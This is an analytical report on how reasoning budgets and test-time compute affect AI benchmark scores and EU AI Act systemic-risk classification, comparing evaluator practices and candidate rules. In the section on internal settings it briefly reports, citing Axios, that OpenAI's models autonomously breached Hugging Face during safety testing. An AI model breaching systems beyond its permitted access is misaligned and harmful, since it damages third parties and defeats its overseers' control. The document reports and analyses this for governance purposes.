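Outsiders cannot always tell how many attempts a company makes, because some products run several in parallel and return a single answer. Comparing the number of tokens charged with the time taken can reveal this. If a model normally writes 100 tokens per second and the company charges for 100,000 tokens after one minute, that is about 17 times what a single attempt could produce in that time. Faster hardware might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. This comparison doesn't work if the company charges only for the final answer.

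The most practical choice for an outside evaluator is to limit tokens, state exactly which ones count, and record each run's cost and time. A regulator that can obtain the number of active parameters should also record FLOP.

### Measuring a score curve

Once an evaluator has chosen a unit, it can measure how the score changes with the budget:

1. Keep the model, tasks, tools and effort label the same throughout.
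2. Choose budgets that differ by a constant factor, such as 100,000, 300,000, 900,000 and 2.7 million tokens.
3. Run every task several times at each budget, and record the tokens used and why each run ended.
4. Count runs that reach the limit without an answer as failures, and report how many there were.
5. Keep raising the budget until the score stops rising or the money runs out.

Increasing the budget by a constant factor at each step suits curves on which each doubling adds about the same number of points. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates on hacking tasks roughly followed this pattern. A constant factor also keeps the cost down, because if each budget is three times the one before, the smaller budgets together cost at most about half as much as the largest.

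McFadyen and colleagues used a cheaper method. They ran each task with one large budget and noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of the best scores from all runs that had reached them by t

where N is the number of runs. A single set of runs therefore gives the whole curve. But a model that expects to have 10 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 100,000, so the left side of the curve may not match what separate small-budget runs would produce. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget, and says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

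This method also cannot detect harm from extra reasoning, because a run keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

How unfinished runs are scored can change the result considerably. METR counts them as failures at each budget. When ARC Prize tested o3 and o4-mini in 2025, the models left many tasks unfinished at high effort. The Decoder reports that they had mostly answered the easier tasks, so an average over the finished ones would have overstated their ability. ARC Prize kept the partial results off its official leaderboards. Its current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks tasks without output as wrong.

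The reason a run ended shows whether a higher token limit could help. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, 34.5 percent of the runs without feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' study ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, none did. The software ended the HealthBench runs because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row, so raising the token limit alone would have changed nothing.

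### Deciding whether the curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test of whether a score is still rising at the largest budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if it is below 1 point, which means the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points.

The raw gain can be misleading because it depends on how much the budget grew. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 10 million added only 1.3 points on average. But the budget grew by only 37 percent, so the slope was about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

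With few tasks, however, the test is very sensitive to chance. The FrontierMath sample had 12 problems with five runs each, or 60 runs per feedback condition. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which gives a slope of 5.5. A single lucky run could therefore make a flat curve appear to be still rising. Evaluators should report the slope with its uncertainty.

A curve can also flatten because the agent software limits the number of steps or the running time. An evaluator should check for this before concluding that the model has reached its own limit.

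AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a model's final score as a lower bound on its capability if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. The evaluator can stop once a candidate model passes a fixed reference score. If the candidate is below that score and still improving, the evaluator can conclude only that it falls short at the budgets tested.

Extending the line to larger budgets is risky. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that each doubling of the number of runs added less than a logarithmic line would predict, and that the share of problems solved would likely level off below 50 percent. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

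#### When money runs out

AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' cyber suite would cost about $3,550. That is affordable for one model at one setting, but the total grows quickly with more models, settings and benchmarks.

The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, suggests using cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the model uses tokens on runs that won't succeed. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point.

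That point is a good guide to whether an attack would be profitable, but a less good guide to what a model can do, because the model can still solve more tasks with a larger budget, at a higher cost per task. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens, and an evaluator who stopped at the most cost-effective budget could miss them.

### What evaluators do

The main independent evaluators publish at least part of their procedures. They choose different limits partly because they are trying to measure different things.

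| Evaluator | Budget or effort | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Six runs per task, up to a token and time limit | Checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues at AISI | 5 to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark | Small budgets may measure the test setup instead of the model |
| Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* | 1 million tokens, with an answer required after 660,000 | The early deadline gives the model its best chance of submitting an answer |
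| Epoch AI, MirrorCode | 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts | Tasks that take people weeks need a budget large enough for a serious attempt |
| ARC Prize | At most $10,000 per run, often at several effort levels | To see how performance changes with the level of reasoning |
| Artificial Analysis | For reasoning models, the largest output each developer allows | Standardised testing that does not unfairly penalise models |

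In its early guidelines, METR (2024) advised evaluators to do as much elicitation as possible, but described its recommendations as informed guesses. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it plotted performance against tokens and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, which suggests that the 32-million-token limit was high enough.

AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that increasing them further would not let a model complete harder tasks. Evaluators sometimes deliberately choose a lower limit. METR cites an AISI test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models would have succeeded too often for AISI to estimate the length of task they could complete. Such a limit helps to rank models but understates what each can do.

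A dollar limit can exclude a model's best result. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize may also leave out an effort level when requests keep timing out, which happens more often at high effort. It discloses and explains these omissions.

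Artificial Analysis says it tests all models under identical conditions, but it gives each reasoning model its own maximum output limit, so the limits differ between models. It lists effort settings separately, as with Gemini 4 Carbon (Low) and Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium), so readers can see the differences. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has also reported the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model.

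Epoch AI's capability index goes further towards capturing the upper end of each model's capabilities. For every benchmark, Epoch AI takes the model's highest score across effort settings and providers. A model tested at five settings therefore has more chances of a high score than one tested at a single setting.

### Models that choose their own effort

When a model chooses its own effort, an evaluator can set an upper limit but not the amount the model actually uses.

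A limit on tokens per question can affect two models differently even if they use the same number of tokens on average. Suppose one model uses 20,000 tokens on both an easy question and a hard one, while another uses 2,000 on the easy question and 38,000 on the hard one. A limit of 20,000 tokens per question doesn't affect the first model but cuts off the second about halfway through the hard question. METR notes that a fixed budget for every task and an average budget spread according to difficulty measure different things, but it does not recommend one over the other.

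A fairer test would set a token limit that few runs reach and report each model's score alongside the number of tokens it used. This gives one point per model instead of a curve, because an evaluator cannot easily make a model that regulates its own reasoning use more tokens. Lower limits would add points, but those would measure how the model performs when it is cut off rather than when it reasons less on its own.

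None of the evaluators' procedures appears to include a special rule for these models, but they handle the model's choices differently:

- METR lets the agent work until it submits an answer or reaches the limit, then checks whether the limit was high enough.
- McFadyen and colleagues' software partly overrides the model's decision to stop. After each answer it invites another, until the model repeats itself, uses up its tokens or learns that it has succeeded.
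- On FrontierMath, Epoch AI tells the model its limits and lets it decide when to answer, up to 660,000 tokens.
- ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis run the settings a provider offers and report what they cost.

These methods work less well when a router outside the model picks the effort level, because the router may choose differently when the evaluator repeats the test. Unless the provider reports the choice for each request, the evaluator can only infer it from the token count, the bill and the response time. Epoch AI publishes logs with token counts for many of its own tests, which lets outsiders look for such changes between runs.

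## Which configuration should decide the comparison?

A regulator could run each model at its highest offered setting, run each at its default, give both equal compute or cost, give both the budget a determined user could plausibly spend, or compare the whole score curves. These five rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models. The most defensible approach is probably to compare the best score each model reaches within the same generous spending limit and publish both curves alongside. Providers can change their maximum and default settings too easily, and the curves alone don't decide the comparison.

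### One example under all five rules

In a hypothetical example, the reference model costs $20 per million tokens and the candidate costs $5. Both use 10,000 tokens per question by default.

| Tokens per question | Reference score | Cost | Candidate score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | $0.02 | 45 | $0.005 |
| 10,000 (default) | 70 | $0.20 | 66 | $0.05 |
| 100,000 | 80 | $2.00 | 76 | $0.50 |
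| 1,000,000 | Not offered | – | 86 | $5.00 |

At equal cost, the candidate gets four times as many tokens as the reference. Nobody has tested it at 4,000, 40,000 or 400,000 tokens, but its scores there can be estimated by assuming that they rise steadily with the logarithm of the token count. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.602, so each estimate lies 60.2 percent of the way between two measured scores:

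- 45 + 0.602 × (66 − 45) = 57.6
- 66 + 0.602 × (76 − 66) = 72.0
- 76 + 0.602 × (86 − 76) = 82.0

| Rule | Reference | Candidate | Does the candidate match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest offered settings | 80 | 86 | Yes |
| Defaults | 70 | 66 | No |
| Equal tokens | 55, 70, 80 | 45, 66, 76 | No |
| Equal cost | 55, 70, 80 | 57.6, 72.0, 82.0 | Yes |
| Determined user with $5 per question, one run each | 80 | 86 | Yes |
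| Whole curve | – | – | Depends on how the regulator reads it |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a 2-point lead at equal cost is weak evidence that the candidate is better. The regulator also has to decide how close counts as a match, which can matter as much as the setting. If it accepted a gap of 4 points, the candidate would match at the defaults and at equal budgets of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

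The Act's aims support more than one rule. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the Code's safety chapter, reprints the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Reach depends mostly on the settings that many people use, while foreseeable harm can come from a few people who use much more compute. A third aim, implied by the words "match or exceed", is to rank models fairly.

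### Each model at its highest offered setting

Caparelli Piochi comes closest to proposing this rule, though for tests of dangerous capabilities rather than for the comparison with the frontier. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget per call that anyone can configure, and evaluators would test at that maximum. Auditors could check the declaration against signed API specifications and detailed logs. Caparelli Piochi suggests putting these requirements in technical annexes to the Code of Practice, and argues that meeting them would take no research breakthrough.

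The argument for the rule is that customers can buy this performance. A test at a lower setting would miss abilities that the provider already sells, which would defeat the Act's safety purpose.

But in the example, the candidate's maximum is ten times the reference's, so the comparison partly measures how much reasoning each company chooses to sell. The reference was still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached its cap, so its score of 80 may reflect the cap more than the model's ability. A supporter could reply that a customer can get 86 from one run of the candidate but not from one run of the reference. That is a good argument about what customers can do, but a weaker one about which model is more advanced.

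A provider might also argue that extra compute is separate from capability, but this argument is unlikely to succeed. The Code does list access to computational power, along with access to tools, among a model's "affordances", which it separates from capabilities. However, it also names adapting test-time compute as a way to bring out a model's capabilities.

A provider could exploit the rule more easily by lowering its cap. If the candidate's provider stopped selling runs above 100,000 tokens, the candidate would score 76 against 80 and fall short. Customers could still split a long job into many calls, each continuing from the last, and a hundred calls at the cap would use 10 million tokens. Caparelli Piochi recognises that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls, so a provider would need to declare a maximum per task as well as per call.

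Users of models with downloadable weights set their own limits. Caparelli Piochi would have the developers of these models disclose a budget in the documentation instead, but the disclosure would not restrict anyone.

Checking the declarations also depends on the provider's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how companies run their models. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but counting them as ready assumes that the company cooperates and that users have limited skills and resources. None was adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

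### Each model at its default

Nobody prominent seems to advocate making the default setting a legal rule, but testers apply it whenever they leave the setting unchanged. Most people presumably use it, so it fits the part of the Act concerned with reach. The Code's requirement to match a model's expected use also gives it some support.

Companies choose defaults for commercial reasons, such as speed and cost, so two companies' defaults may have nothing in common. The people most likely to cause serious harm would also change the default setting. The Code recognises this kind of risk, in which a small number of actors can have a disproportionate impact.

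A regulator could make the rule less arbitrary by using the setting at which customers buy the most tokens, whatever the provider calls the default. That would measure ordinary use better, but it would still miss the rare user who pays for more reasoning. Hobbhahn and colleagues want only to find relative differences between models, but they still say that tests of agents should not be "terribly underelicited". In the example, the default lowers the candidate's score by 20 points and the reference's by 10, so it hardly meets even that standard.

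The default is also the easiest setting to manipulate. If the candidate's provider lowered its default to 1,000 tokens before the test, the gap would grow from 4 points to 25. Customers could turn the setting back up, so the provider would lose very little.

### Both models at equal compute or cost

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range when tracking progress and setting safety thresholds. Equal budgets remove one difference between the models, so more of the remaining gap reflects their training. This approach best serves the Act's aim of identifying models that match the most advanced ones.

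AISI's hacking test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens already works much like this. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. But *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models from the past year, the horizon also grew about 60 percent faster from one release to the next at the larger budget. A low shared budget can therefore hide much of a new model's advantage.

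It can also make two models appear to match when neither has enough tokens to finish. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours for *The Last Ones*, its simulated attack on a company network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, a weak candidate and the best model would therefore both have a completion rate of zero.

Tests that are too easy also fail to separate models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Equal budgets make a fair comparison only if the tasks separate the models at those budgets, which is one reason to test at a range of budgets.

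The regulator also has to choose whether to compare models at equal token counts or at equal cost. In the example, the reference wins at every shared token count and the candidate wins at every shared cost. Cost is probably the better basis for a law about effects on the market, because it determines what people can afford to do with a model. Tokens or FLOP are more useful for finding out which model performs better with a given amount of computation.

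However, providers set their own prices. The candidate needs about 2.5 times as many tokens as the reference to score 70 or 80, so the two models would tie at those scores if the candidate cost $8 per million tokens. Its provider could list a price of $9, which would put the candidate behind at the reference's default and maximum budgets, and then give most customers a 50 percent discount. To prevent this, the regulator would have to use the average price customers actually pay.

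### The budget of a determined user

The Code takes this approach when it requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse a model. At least some developers already test this way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that hacking tests have used flexible token limits, and that results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have counted success within five attempts. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposes that companies update their preparedness frameworks, which are their plans for managing dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

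This rule best fits the Act's concern with foreseeable harm, but someone has to decide what a determined user could spend. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one possible attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so a tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 of them. Compute costs would hardly limit such a group if it had only a few valuable targets, but they matter much more for someone who wants to do millions of small tasks.

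The lack of a natural stopping point is a serious objection. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of test-time compute, with no plateau. In such a case, the score depends largely on the budget the tester chooses. Ord's objection that the law is meant to classify models rather than their uses also applies.

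Testing both models under the same published budget addresses much of this concern. The test then measures how well each model does with, say, $5 per question, which doesn't depend on what any particular customer does. A larger budget also raises the reference model's score, so it doesn't automatically make every candidate look advanced.

But if the test lets one model split its budget across several runs, it must allow the same for the other. With $5 per question, a user could run the candidate once at its maximum or the reference twice at its cap. Suppose the user can check the answers, and a second run of either model solves 30 percent of the questions the first run missed. The reference would then score 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 86 and tie with the candidate's single run. But the user could also split the candidate's budget into two runs of 500,000 tokens. Each would score about 83 alone, and together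 they would score 83 + 0.3 × 17, or about 88. The candidate would still be ahead, but by about 2 points instead of the 6 in the simple comparison.

A provider could impose rate limits or monthly spending caps, then argue for a smaller budget because no user could spend more. But determined users can open several accounts. The Commission also generally does not let safety measures take a model out of the category, which would be a good reason to disregard such limits.

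### The whole score curve

Several evaluators and researchers want test results at many compute budgets instead of one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability over a range of test-time compute. Noam Brown proposes judging models by curves of performance against compute. Caparelli Piochi suggests a benchmark that tests models at several budgets, up to the maximum available in deployment.

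A curve shows whether the choice of budget matters. McFadyen and colleagues raised token limits above the levels evaluators usually set and measured the average gain across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
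| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a regulator could use almost any budget above the usual one. On the first two benchmarks, the gains also varied widely between models, so raising the budget could change the models' ranking.

McFadyen and colleagues also suggest reporting whether a gain comes from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, or using fewer tokens. New tasks probably matter most for classification, because a model that solves tasks the reference can't solve could create a new risk, while one that does the same tasks with fewer tokens may spread an existing risk.

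However, the law requires a yes-or-no answer, and comparing two curves may not give one because they can cross. METR describes several ways to reduce a curve to a single figure but doesn't recommend one for general use. One of them, the expenditure horizon, was designed to compare a model with people, but it can also compare two models. The table applies these measures to the example.

| Measure | Result in the example | When it fails |
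|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost | At $0.20, the candidate scores 72 and the reference 70 | Scores are still rising, so another budget may give another answer |
| Score at the plateau | No result, because both models are still improving | The curve never levels off |
| Cost of a fixed score | A score of 80 costs $1.26 with the candidate and $2.00 with the reference | One model never reaches the score |
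| Score adjusted for cost | About 71 for the candidate and 69 for the reference, if a right answer is worth $10 | Nobody agrees on the value of a right answer |
| Expenditure horizon, the largest shared budget at which the candidate matches | It matches at every shared budget | The curves have similar slopes |

To adjust the scores for cost, the evaluator finds the budget beyond which extra spending costs more than it gains. If a right answer is worth $10, one percentage point is worth 10 cents per question, and the best budget for either model is about $0.43 per question. At that budget, the candidate scores 75.4 and the reference 73.4. Subtracting 4.3 points for the cost gives the figures in the table.

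Every measure that gives a result favours the candidate, but only because the calculations use dollars. To score 80, the candidate uses about 251,000 tokens and the reference uses 100,000. The choice of unit therefore affects this example more than the choice of measure. A small error in either model's scores could also reverse the order across the whole range from $0.20 to $2.00, where the two curves run parallel and only 2 points apart.

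Curves cost more to produce than single scores. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising compute costs are straining evaluators, and that some get far less time with models before release. A regulator could save money by first testing at one moderate and one high reasoning budget, then measuring more of the curve only if the two results disagree or the gap is small.

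A provider that supplies its own curve can also choose where the curve ends. If the candidate's provider stopped at 100,000 tokens and plotted scores against tokens, the candidate would appear to trail at every point shown. The regulator would have to fix the range, the unit and how to read the curve before anyone runs the tests.

### Combining the rules

A shared spending limit could combine the strengths of these rules. The regulator would publish a limit per task and take each model's best score within it, at any setting, with both models allowed the same tools and number of attempts. The evidence would include both curves up to that limit. In the example, with a limit of $2 per question, the candidate scores 82 and the reference 80, based on one run each. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines prescribe this rule, but they appear to allow it.

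The comparison should use the upper end of the range of reasoning settings, not any point where the candidate leads. A small, cheap model that scores 57 however much it reasons would beat the reference at $0.02 per question, where the reference scores 55, but it could not do what the reference does at $2. Counting any lead as a match would therefore include many models that are far from the frontier.

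Short questions and long projects probably need separate compute limits. AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. This evidence covers only hacking and software tasks.

The regulator should use the same limits to choose the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the threshold between the least capable model in the most advanced group and the best model outside it, but those two models could swap ranks as the budget rises. A regulator that chose the reference from a ranking at default settings and then tested candidates at a high budget could compare them with the wrong model.

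If a modest change to the limit reverses the result, the benchmark does not settle whether the model reaches the frontier. The Commission could then give more weight to the other criteria for designation, such as the model's autonomy and number of users.

### Errors from mixed settings

The candidate scores 86 at its maximum setting, 16 points above the reference's 70 at its default. The candidate scores 66 at its own default, 14 points below the reference's 80 at its maximum. Changing only the settings therefore shifts the gap by 30 points. When both models use the same setting, the candidate leads by 6 points at maximum and trails by 4 at default.

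The first mistake can make an ordinary model look like a leader. With 100,000 tokens, the candidate scores 76, which is 6 points above the reference's default score but 4 points below the reference's score with the same number of tokens. The second mistake would help a provider that wants to avoid classification. Either mistake can happen by accident when someone takes one score from a company's launch announcement and the other from an outside test.

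Matching token limits is not enough if the rest of the procedure differs. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting the model give further answers within a run added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Two testers with the same limit could therefore get results about 16 points apart. An old reference score could also make a new candidate look better than it is, because token limits have risen. FrontierMath's early test software allowed 100,000 tokens, while 1 million is now common.

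Comparing models at different settings can still save work when the result is clear. If a candidate at low effort beats the reference at its maximum, it will also win at equal or higher settings, provided that more reasoning does not lower its score. If a candidate at its maximum cannot reach the reference's default score, it is almost certainly behind. These comparisons are safe because the difference in settings favors the model that scores lower.

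### A setting too costly for ordinary use

Suppose a developer sells a setting that costs $1,000 per question, and its model matches the frontier only at that setting. The model would count as reaching the frontier under the highest-setting rule but not under the default rule. The equal-cost rule would give the reference $1,000 per question too. A determined user might pay that much for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in widely used software.

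High compute use does limit how far a risk can spread. Ord points out that if a model needs a hundred times as much compute per task, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many tasks at once. This is a good reason to treat a compute-heavy setting differently from one that millions of people use.

But the protection may not last. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median fall of 73-fold a year for scores on Artificial Analysis's index. After a year, the $1,000 result would cost about $14 at that median rate, or about $111 at the slowest rate in Cottier's range.

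These estimates track the cheapest model that reaches each score, often a newer one, so they show how soon an ability becomes affordable but not how soon this particular setting will. The frontier will probably also have moved by then. The regulator could therefore exclude the $1,000 setting from the main comparison if it exceeds the shared limit, but still consider it as evidence of foreseeable harm when deciding on designation.

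### A setting used only inside the company

A developer might limit customers to 10,000 tokens per question while its own staff use a million. If the candidate's developer did this, the candidate would score 66 at the highest setting offered to customers, 14 points below the reference. At the setting the staff use, it would score 86 and be 6 points ahead.

The law gives some support for counting the internal setting. According to Ansari, the Act applies to AI systems that companies deploy internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out how its obligations apply to the way a company runs its models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines use of a model to include the signatory's own use. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and developers' own staff are the most likely to use that ability. The Code's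 duties begin only after classification, so these passages can guide the comparison but don't settle it.

Harm can also occur before customers have access. Axios reports that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. A rule that covers only what customers can buy is therefore too narrow, although the report does not link the breach to a reasoning setting.

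The highest-setting rule should therefore cover any setting that anyone can use, including the provider's staff. The default rule would miss internal use. Equal budgets and a determined-user budget would include it if the evaluator could run the model beyond the public cap, which would require the provider to grant access. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would also need the reference model's internal settings, and its developer may be a competitor that doesn't want to share them.

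### A reference result with undisclosed compute

Suppose the reference's developer announces a score of 88 without saying how much compute it used. The candidate's best score of 86 would no longer match. If the reference kept gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, reaching 88 would take about 631,000 tokens and cost $12.62 per question. The candidate would score about 84 with the same number of tokens. But the developer might have chosen the best of many attempts, which would make the estimate meaningless.

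The regulator should rerun the reference model at a known budget or ask its developer what settings it used. AISI recommends that evaluators disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which would usually be enough to repeat the test. While the settings behind the reference model's score of 88 are unknown, a provider can hardly use that score to show that its own model falls short of the frontier, because it cannot show that the two scores are comparable.

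If neither a new test nor the details are available, the Code's rules for comparing a new model with a safe reference model offer a precedent. They require "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, and a wider safety margin when information is missing. The wider margin makes it harder for a provider to claim that its model is no more dangerous than the reference. With a similar margin in the frontier comparison, a candidate slightly below the reference would count as a match. That is reasonable when a provider contests the presumption and bears the burden of proof, but when the burden falls on the Commission, uncertainty about the reference should count against designation.

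## What happens when the available effort changes after classification?

A model's reasoning budget can grow after the Commission has settled its status, even if the weights don't change. If the Commission has classified the model, the provider's duties extend to the new setting. If the Commission accepted that the model falls short of the frontier, the provider may have to notify the Commission again. If the model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train and the Commission never assessed it, no rule requires anyone to report the change, so the Commission has to notice it and designate the model itself.

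The table covers four ways the budget can grow after a finding that the model falls short. Renotification is possible only if the Commission made that finding in a formal decision.

| Change | Who controls the effort | Does the finding still hold? | What could reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider raises the token cap | The provider | Not if the new scores reach the frontier | Renotification because the facts changed, or designation |
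| The provider withholds a high setting until after testing | The provider | Doubtful from the start if it knew the results | Renotification because the information was incomplete, or designation |
| A customer adds repeated attempts or search | The customer, within the provider's prices and rate limits | Usually, if the reference model gains as much | Designation |
| Users run open weights | Each user | Only for the budget tested | Designation, or renotification if the facts changed |

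### When the provider changes the setting

If the European Commission accepts a provider's arguments against classification, its decision will require the provider to notify it again after a "substantial change in any of the facts" behind the decision. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider must also do so when it learns that such a change is coming. A provider that plans a much higher effort cap may therefore have to report it before launch.

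Suppose the candidate from the previous section took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its provider offered at most 100,000 tokens per question when it contested the presumption. The candidate scored 76 and the reference 80, so the Commission accepted the provider's arguments. The provider then starts offering a million tokens per question, and the candidate scores 86. A comparison at default settings would not change. But the candidate would now lead at the highest settings and under a shared limit of $2 per question, where its score would rise from 76 to about 82.

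Whether the new cap counts as a substantial change depends on what the Commission wrote in its decision. If the decision relies on a score of 76 with 100,000 tokens, the provider can point out that the model still gets that score. If it relies on 76 being the score at the highest available setting, that is no longer true. The Commission could avoid this dispute by recording the highest setting in the decision and requiring a new notification before the provider exceeds it.

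If the candidate took only 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, there would be no decision to reopen. The provider could raise the cap without telling the Commission, because only training compute currently triggers notification. The Commission would have to use its power of designation instead.

A classified model stays classified at every effort setting, but its provider has more to assess when a higher setting becomes available. The Commission expects the provider to assess systemic risks continuously, and more thoroughly before key decisions in the model's life. Launching a much higher effort setting could well be such a decision. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, the assessment should also cover the computing resources that people can reasonably be expected to have when running the model, which includes those used by any setting the provider plans to sell.

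The main difference between withholding a high setting until after the test and raising the cap later is what the provider knew. If the provider had already measured a score of 86 with a million tokens, leaving out that result could make the submission substantially incomplete, which is a separate ground for reversing the decision. If nobody had run the setting but the provider planned to sell it, a forecast should have covered it.

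The Commission would still have to prove what the company knew. Unlike the launch date, the dates of internal tests are not public. The Commission can ask for the test results, but it would need some reason to suspect that they exist.

### When a customer adds attempts or search

Suppose a customer runs the candidate twice, with 100,000 tokens each time, and can check its answers. If the second run solves 30 percent of the questions the first one missed, the score rises from 76 to 76 + 0.3 × 24, or about 83. That is higher than the reference's 80 from a single run, but the reference scores 86 if its second run also solves 30 percent of the questions it missed, as in the previous section. The candidate still trails, so the earlier finding holds. That finding could fail if running twice helps one model much more than the other.

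Such a method may not exist when the Commission decides. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recursive self-aggregation, which uses more computation at answer time. With this technique, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. A published technique can therefore make a finding out of date for every customer at once, even if the provider does nothing.

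Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and new research, and retest released models when better techniques appear. For a classified model, this would fit the provider's duty to keep assessing risk. For other models, nobody has that duty, so the Commission and its scientific panel would have to watch for better techniques.

### When users run the weights themselves

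Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the token cap, force the model to keep reasoning or run thousands of attempts. The developer remains the provider under the Act but controls none of this. The available effort also grows as computation gets cheaper and users write better software. There may be no particular day on which it changes, and a finding based on $5 per question can become outdated without any new release.

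The developer could write a token limit into the licence, but it would then probably lose the Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission expects an open-source licence to permit use with almost no restrictions, apart from terms such as attribution and reasonable safety limits on especially risky applications. A general token limit doesn't fit either exception, and the developer could hardly enforce it.

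The developer can more easily publish a recommended setting. To qualify for the exemptions, it already has to publish information about using the model, which may include the appropriate configuration for the intended uses. An evaluator could start testing at the recommended setting, but couldn't infer from it how much reasoning effort a determined user will have the model use.

The cost of running a model limits some users. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects that rapid growth in the computation used at deployment will make open-weight models somewhat less important, presumably because a copy of the weights is worth less to someone who can't afford to run the model at length. This cost offers much less protection against a well-funded group that needs only a few good answers.

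Mistakes in classifying open-weight models are also harder to correct. The Commission can require a provider to recall a model, but the provider can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to test open-weight models with a large reasoning budget before release, even if the developer recommends a small one.

### Why the modification test misses extra effort

A company that changes another company's model can become the provider of the changed version. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission uses

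training compute used for the modification / training compute of the original model > 1/3

For an original model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes it with 7 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit and becomes the provider of the new version. If the original was classified, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. If the company instead uses that compute for longer answers and repeated attempts, it has used no training compute, so its ratio is zero however much the scores improve.

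If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose this criterion with retraining in mind. It expects a modification of that size to involve a lot of new data and to change the model significantly. It made the limit relative because training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a larger model. A higher effort setting adds no data and changes no weights, so neither reason applies to it.

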